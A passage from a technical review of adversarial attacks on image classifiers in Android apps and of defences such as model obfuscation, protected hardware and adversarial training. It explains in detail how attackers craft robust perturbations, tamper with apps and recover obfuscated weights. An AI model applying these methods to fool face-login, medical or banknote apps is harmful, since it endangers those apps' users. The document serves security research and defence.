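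Hammel recommends using larger stickers, which resist noise better, and searching many arrangements for the one with the best score. In an illustration with four arrangements, the scores ranged from 0.4% to 92.1%. The search can require millions of trials, so Hammel moves it into a virtual scene, where the attacker can also vary the angle and lighting.

An attacker with gradients can prepare for different conditions more directly. The attacks described earlier increase the model's loss on one exact picture. To prepare for a camera, the attacker can increase the average loss over n simulated photographs:

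(1/n) × [J(θ, T₁(x′), y) + … + J(θ, Tₙ(x′), y)]

Each T stands for a change the camera might introduce, such as a small rotation or a darker exposure. Suppose one alteration raises the loss by 5 in the first of five simulated photographs and has no effect in the others, for an average of 1. A second raises it by 2 in all five, for an average of 2. The method selects the second, even though the first raises the loss more under ideal conditions. Mamede and colleagues used this type of attack on deepfake detectors, but with digital pictures.

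An alteration that survives all these changes may have to be larger and easier to see. This matters less if the user is blind or the app works without anyone watching, but in other settings it can defeat the purpose. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, that stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. They point out that an obvious sticker could draw attention to someone trying to avoid it. The patch also worked much less well on other face-recognition models, though an attacker who had extracted the model in use would avoid that problem.

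### Modified apps

In the remaining case, the attacker changes the app and persuades someone to install it. In *Beyond the Model*, Ye Sang, Yujin Huang and two coauthors left the model unchanged and tampered with the code that prepares the picture. If that code gives the model a face turned on its side, for example, the model may fail to detect it. The attacker doesn't need to understand the model or calculate a perturbation.

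The researchers collected 1,046 apps from Google Play and found that 517 used TFLite. Of these, 320 used ML Kit, a Google package with ready-made functions such as face detection. They report successful attacks on 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%), but this is the share of apps into which they managed to insert code. They show the effect in only two apps. Changing the picture's rotation stopped face detection from working in one and stopped the other from separating a person from the background. They also changed the picture's size in Google's sample face-detection code and found that larger pictures slowed detection.

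The 81.56% therefore isn't comparable to the success rates for adversarial images. About 90% of the ML Kit apps used face detection, so the usual result might be that a photo feature stops working. Users would probably notice that, but they could miss a false medical or banknote reading.

The researchers assumed that an attacker could distribute a modified app through a third-party store, and cited earlier work as evidence that such stores seldom check apps carefully. They did not test whether anyone would install one. Some modified apps could not be installed, and the researchers did not try to overcome strong encryption.

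An attacker who can get someone to install a modified app has little need for adversarial examples. The same app could show a false result whatever the model predicted, or steal the user's data. In the introduction to the 2026 review, Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who hides a backdoor in a traffic-sign app and places triggers on real signs. The attacker would need to get the modified app onto the driver's phone and have access to the signs, so this attack has the same delivery problems that they raise later in the review.

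### Whether attackers would use gradients

Attackers who can deliver the altered input may still not find it worth the effort. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers generally use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial attacks low priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues drew some of their evidence from a security company's detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal information. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. They found that the vast majority of these pages differed from anything in the training data, and that a small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades.

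Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the query count was a poor measure of effort. They then reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the cost of human work.

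These findings don't apply directly to phone apps. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as several layers of checks, the first of which block attackers who send many queries. A person testing an app on their own phone may face no such limit. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can't obtain the model's gradients and aren't meant to query it, but neither reason holds for an app with a readable model.

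Attacks on apps can also be quick to compute, as Deng and colleagues found with their tool. Their running times exclude the work of building the tool, which is the kind of work Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to count. But once such a tool exists, delivering the altered picture may be harder than computing it.

Attackers can produce adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests them and keeps the best. Huang and Chen's random-noise attack on apps probably worked similarly. Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients therefore doesn't rule out deliberately altered inputs.

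Raff and colleagues largely agree with Apruzzese and colleagues, and argue that most companies have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks. They make an exception for products that users can take apart to study the model, such as the antivirus program Cylance. Outsiders worked out which text the program associated with harmless files, and adding that text to malicious files made the program classify them as harmless. Many Android apps expose their models in the same way. But while malware writers control the files they send to victims, someone attacking a skin-cancer app usually has no control over the photograph.

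### The record of real incidents

In work presented in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident they could attribute to adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They concluded that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases in 2025, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. They excluded cases without independent details and those that relied only on human effort. Several of the eight were demonstrations by researchers. The tax-office fraud was a real crime, but the criminals used deepfakes. None of the eight involved an image classifier extracted from an Android app.

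Neither search covered 2026 or looked specifically for attacks on Android apps. Such attacks would also be hard to find in public records. A user who gets a wrong label may take it for an ordinary mistake, particularly if the alteration is too small to see, and may have no reason to keep the picture that caused it.

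## Defences and what they cost (2021 to 2026)

Developers can defend an on-device model by hiding it, so that attackers can't use it to compute altered pictures, or by training it to classify altered pictures correctly. Research on phones has concentrated on hiding. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues describe four kinds of defence: obfuscation, which scrambles the model; authorization, which ties it to one app; execution in protected hardware; and watermarking, which helps owners recognise stolen copies. None of these is meant to make the model itself better at classifying altered pictures. They list protected hardware and watermarking as defences against theft only, but say software obfuscation also hinders adversarial attacks.

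### Why hiding leaves the weakness in place

A protected model has to give users the same answers as before, so any altered picture that fooled the original also fools the protected version. Hiding the model can only make such pictures harder to find.

If an app's model was fine-tuned from a public network, the attacker can look for adversarial pictures on that network instead. The network is often easy to guess because so many app classifiers are based on MobileNets. The attacker can also prepare pictures on several candidate networks and see which network's pictures fool the app most often.

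Hiding a model can still reduce an attacker's success considerably, because adversarial images computed on a rebuilt model work much better than those computed on a surrogate. But it would not have stopped Cao and colleagues, who trained their surrogates on the apps' outputs without reading any of the models.

### Scrambling the model file

In July 2023, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that scrambles a TFLite model and builds a modified TFLite library to run it. The tool makes five changes:

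- It replaces the name of each layer's operation with a random string. A convolution might become "Tozwyu".
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled library.
- It records false output sizes for the layers.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It inserts extra layers that have no effect on the answer.

The modified library ignores the false information and runs the original computation. The scrambled and original versions of all ten models tested gave identical outputs on 1,000 random inputs per model. Two of the ten came from Android apps (the fruit and skin-cancer models) and the rest from TensorFlow Hub.

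The researchers then tried to read the models with three conversion tools, a program that extracts data from TFLite files, and Huang and Chen's method for identifying the base network. Without protection, each conversion tool worked on nine or ten of the models, the extraction program read all ten, and the identification method worked on eight. With all five changes, every method failed on every model.

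The test against adversarial attacks was much narrower. The researchers tried to run FGSM, BIM and PGD with existing software, which could not compute any altered pictures because it could not convert the scrambled models. They did not test the protected models with pictures computed on a base network or another surrogate. They acknowledge that the scrambling tool doesn't stop attacks that only query the model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that scrambling blocks existing gradient tools, but it did not measure how often attackers succeed by other methods.

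### The weights have to be somewhere

The modified library must use the correct weights while it runs to give correct answers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *DynaMO* to break the earlier tool, which had the same lead author. They attached a data-collecting function to the step at which TFLite loads a layer's weights. To find the extra layers, they made each layer in turn pass its input through unchanged, and identified it as a decoy if the model's answer stayed the same.

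This took 5 to 20 minutes per model. It recovered 98.76% of the weights from scrambled versions of the same ten models and distinguished real layers from decoys 99.89% of the time.

DynaMO, the replacement, changes the weights the model runs with. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 2, an input of 1 gives 6. DynaMO might halve the first weight and double the second. The layers then multiply by 1.5 and 4, which still gives 6, but neither original weight is ever in memory. The tool picks these pairs of changes at random and can place the two changes several layers apart.

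MobileNets complicate this because they often apply a function called ReLU6, which raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 6 to 6. If a layer's output of 8 has been halved to 4, ReLU6 leaves it alone, and doubling it afterwards gives 8 instead of the correct 6. DynaMO solves the problem by inserting a layer that restores the scale and applies the limit again. For a scale factor a between 0 and 1,

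ReLU6((1/a) · ReLU6(a · x)) = ReLU6(x)

The extraction method recovered 52.52% of the weights from models protected by DynaMO, with a range of 25% to 69% across individual models. This result is usually compared with 98.76%, which is the recovery rate for models protected by ModelObfuscator, not unprotected ones. The method also mistook nearly all the decoy layers for real ones.

Zhou and colleagues write that attackers can't detect the scaling unless they know the original weights. But if a model was fine-tuned with frozen layers, attackers can get those layers' original weights from the public base network. If three public weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and the app's corresponding weights are 0.12, −0.3 and 0.06, every ratio is 0.6, which is the scale factor. Quantisation would make the ratios less exact, but probably not enough to hide the pattern.

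An attacker who only wants to fool the model may not need the original weights. The scaled weights and extra layers together compute the same function as the original model, so a faithful copy of them would have the same gradient. The study counts a weight as recovered only if it is within 0.0001 of the original, so a perfectly copied but scaled weight counts as a failure. The attacker would also need to know what each layer does, and the method correctly identified only 57.60% of the operations. But much of that shortfall comes from the decoys, which an attacker could copy with the rest of the model.

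The researchers tested DynaMO only against attempts to extract or convert the model, not against adversarial examples, so the drop from 98.76% to 52.52% doesn't mean that attacks on the model's predictions would succeed half as often. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), another review, lists both tools as defences against extraction and reverse engineering, which fits the evidence better than Huang and colleagues' broader classification.

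### What scrambling costs

ModelObfuscator is usually said to add about 1% to running time and 20% to memory use, and the measurements support both figures. Processing 1,000 inputs took an average of 110.2 seconds instead of 108.8, an increase of 1.3%, but this was on a workstation, not a phone. The 20% was measured as working memory, although the paper's introduction describes it as storage.

One large model, MiDaS, dominates the memory average. Its memory use rose by only 7%, while that of MobileNet, the network most relevant to app classifiers, rose by more than half:

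| Protection | Ten-model average | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator, 2023 test | 62.2 to 74.8 MB (+20%) | 33.1 to 50.5 MB (+53%) |
| ModelObfuscator, 2024 test | 58.4 to 72.8 MB (+25%) | 23.9 to 38.0 MB (+59%) |
| DynaMO, 2024 test | 58.4 to 74.8 MB (+28%) | 23.9 to 39.2 MB (+64%) |

These are peak figures, measured with every intermediate result kept in memory, so an app that discards results as it goes might use less. DynaMO's 28.1% includes the overhead of ModelObfuscator, on which it builds. DynaMO alone added 2 MB on average. The 2024 test also covered a phone processor, where the average time rose 1.2%, from 73.9 to 74.8 seconds per 1,000 inputs.

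The download grows too, because the modified library needs separate code for each renamed layer. ModelObfuscator increased the combined size of the library and model by 3.2 to 59.8 MB (9.3 MB for MobileNet). The larger download could matter more to a developer than a 1% delay.

Scrambling one copy of a model also does little if another copy is readable. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) tested ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder, which turns a model into program code, against an attacker who had information about the original model from elsewhere. Both tools gave partial protection but failed to prevent this kind of leak. An old version of the app might provide such information.

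### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a device's hardware. The rest of the device, including the operating system, can't read its memory. If a phone decrypts and runs a model entirely inside this environment, the method that defeated ModelObfuscator can't collect anything from it. But the environment has limited memory, and the phone's faster processors are usually outside it, so many designs protect only part of the model or disguise the weights they send to those processors.

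The time these defences add varies with the design. According to Huang and colleagues, TZ-LLM, which protects a whole language model, takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first piece of text. TensorShield protects only selected parts of a network and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier protected systems, but needs 23 to 85 minutes of hardware measurements beforehand.

The public base network also helps attackers when weights are disguised. Several systems multiply each column of weights by a secret number and shuffle the columns, but neither step changes a column's direction. Suppose a public column is (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the disguise doubles it to (6.2, 7.8). The cosine similarity between the public and disguised columns, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, is still 0.9996. The ArrowMatch attack uses this similarity to match each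 disguised column to its public counterpart.

Its inventors also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret column to each of the other columns, which changes their directions. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed that using the same secret column for every other column leaves a pattern that an attacker can estimate and remove. They recovered at least 99.92% of the matches between columns without querying the protected model. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

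More secret columns weakened the attack. On one two-class text classifier, agreement with the original fell from 95.53% with 64 secret columns to 48.05% with 512, which is about what guessing would give. However, adding secret columns also increased the work done inside the protected hardware, which these designs are meant to avoid.

Hiding only a few weights has a similar problem. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of a model's weights and keeps the correct values in protected hardware, so a stolen copy is only 10% accurate. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack on this type of disguise as well, which exploits the similarity between private and public weights. *MirageNet* (2026), a more recent protection system, was also tested against attackers who compare weights in this way.

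All these experiments measure model theft. They matter for adversarial attacks mainly because a rebuilt model that nearly always agrees with the original would also make an excellent surrogate. Even perfectly isolating the model would not change its predictions, so a picture altered using a different network could still fool it.

### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted alteration of each picture:

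minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training is a minimax problem in which the attacker alters pictures to maximise the network's loss and the developer chooses weights to minimise that maximum. Finding the exact worst alteration is impractical, so the developer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of pictures and trains the network on the results. With seven PGD steps, each training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The finished model is no larger or slower on the phone, because only its weights have changed.

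The main cost is accuracy on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues, who popularised this method in 2017, measured it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 steps out of 255:

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Pictures altered with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, ordinary training | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Small ResNet, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wider ResNet, ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
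| Wider ResNet, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The small network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy and the wider one lost 7.9. The small network's larger loss is a concern for phones, where networks have to be small. Later methods have improved on these results, and a MobileNet fine-tuned for an app might behave differently, so the table illustrates the trade-off rather than the losses a developer should expect today. Huang and colleagues report no clean or robust accuracy for adversarially trained phone models in their 2026 review.

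Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. The small ResNet gained 42.9 points of accuracy on altered pictures and lost 13.3 on ordinary ones. Its overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 24% of the pictures it received were altered, since 13.3 / (13.3 + 42.9) ≈ 0.24. For a skin-cancer app with no known attackers, adversarial training with these results would cause far more errors than it prevented. The developers of a face-login app might still choose it, because letting in one thief can do much more harm than asking an honest user to try again.

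### Starting from a robust base network

If Google or another publisher trained a public MobileNet to resist attacks, thousands of developers could start from it without doing adversarial training themselves. Unlike hiding the model, this would reduce the shared weakness at its source. Attackers could still download the network, but small changes to an input would alter its features less.

However, fine-tuning could remove part of this resistance, and developers unfreeze layers when the original features don't suit their task well. There is still too little evidence on how much resistance remains after fine-tuning to tell app developers how much protection they would get.

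If most developers switched to the same robust base network, an alteration that still disturbed its features could affect many of their apps.

### The attack researchers' own advice

The 2021 study of Google Play apps and Huang and Chen's 2022 study both ended with suggestions for developers. Neither study tested its suggestions as defences, but later work provides evidence about several of them.

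Encrypting the file of class names would probably delay an attacker without protecting the model for long. Missing class names stopped Huang and Chen's attack on some apps. But an app usually has to show its answer to the user, and Deng and colleagues' tool could usually recover the labels from the app's code.

Zhou and colleagues tested renaming a model's layers as a defence. Renaming alone stopped the conversion tools, but Huang and Chen's method still identified the base network of eight models out of ten, as many as without protection. Moving the weights out of the model file reduced the number to two. Renaming therefore does little to stop an attacker who can still compare the weights with those of public networks.

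**Changing more of the base network.** The 2021 study recommended changing both the structure and the weights as much as possible. Huang and Chen's experiment is the best test of changing the weights, and it showed no benefit. Their two-class attacks fooled the partly retrained models more often than the frozen one, and the fully retrained skin-cancer model was also easy to fool.

Retraining more layers may still be worthwhile for accuracy, but developers shouldn't count it as a security measure. Security depends on how far the features move and in what direction. When Wang and colleagues forced a face model's features away from those of its base network, attacks aimed at a chosen name succeeded much less often, but attacks that accepted any wrong name still usually worked. This defence could help an app in which attackers need to impersonate a particular person, but it would hardly help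 where any error is harmful.

Huang and Chen suggest combining models built on different base networks and letting them vote, so that a picture has to fool most of them. They point out that their attack's success varied between base networks. However, they attacked each model with pictures made for it, so the results don't show how often one picture would fool several models.

If Huang and Chen's enhanced attack fooled MobileNetV2, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 independently, at the success rates it achieved on each (44%, 22% and 20%), at least two of the three would be wrong 19% of the time. A majority vote would therefore be hardly better than using ResNet50V2 alone. The vote would do better if the models made different wrong guesses, or if the attacker had prepared the picture on only one of them. But an attacker who has extracted all three can search for an alteration that raises their average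 loss. The app would also have to store and run three networks instead of one.

Huang and Chen's other suggestions are meant to keep attackers away from the model. Packing an app encrypts its code until it runs, but an attacker can still copy the model out of memory once it is running. They also mention TF-Trusted, which runs TensorFlow models in protected Intel hardware, but most Android phones have ARM processors. The 2021 study proposed blurring the model's confidence scores, but this would not have stopped Cao and colleagues, who trained their surrogates on labels alone.

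### What developers and platforms do

The available evidence on developers' use of defences concerns model hiding, and most of it is old. Most of the machine-learning apps in Sun and colleagues' Google Play sample did not encrypt their models. No comparable count exists for adversarial training, which is hard for an outsider to detect because it leaves no distinctive mark in the app file. Zhou and colleagues published the code for ModelObfuscator and DynaMO, but they did not evaluate DynaMO with app developers.

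Developers may leave models unprotected partly because defences are inconvenient to use. MMGuard, a tool that makes a model work only inside its own app, succeeded on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up time. Protected hardware requires support from model formats, software libraries and several kinds of processor. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that phones still had no widely adopted system that provides this support without extra work for the developer.

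In 2022, Huang and Chen asked the makers of deep-learning frameworks to build encryption into their products. MindSpore, Huawei's framework, can obfuscate a model so that it computes correctly only if the app supplies an extra value. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can unpack the app and find that value in its code.
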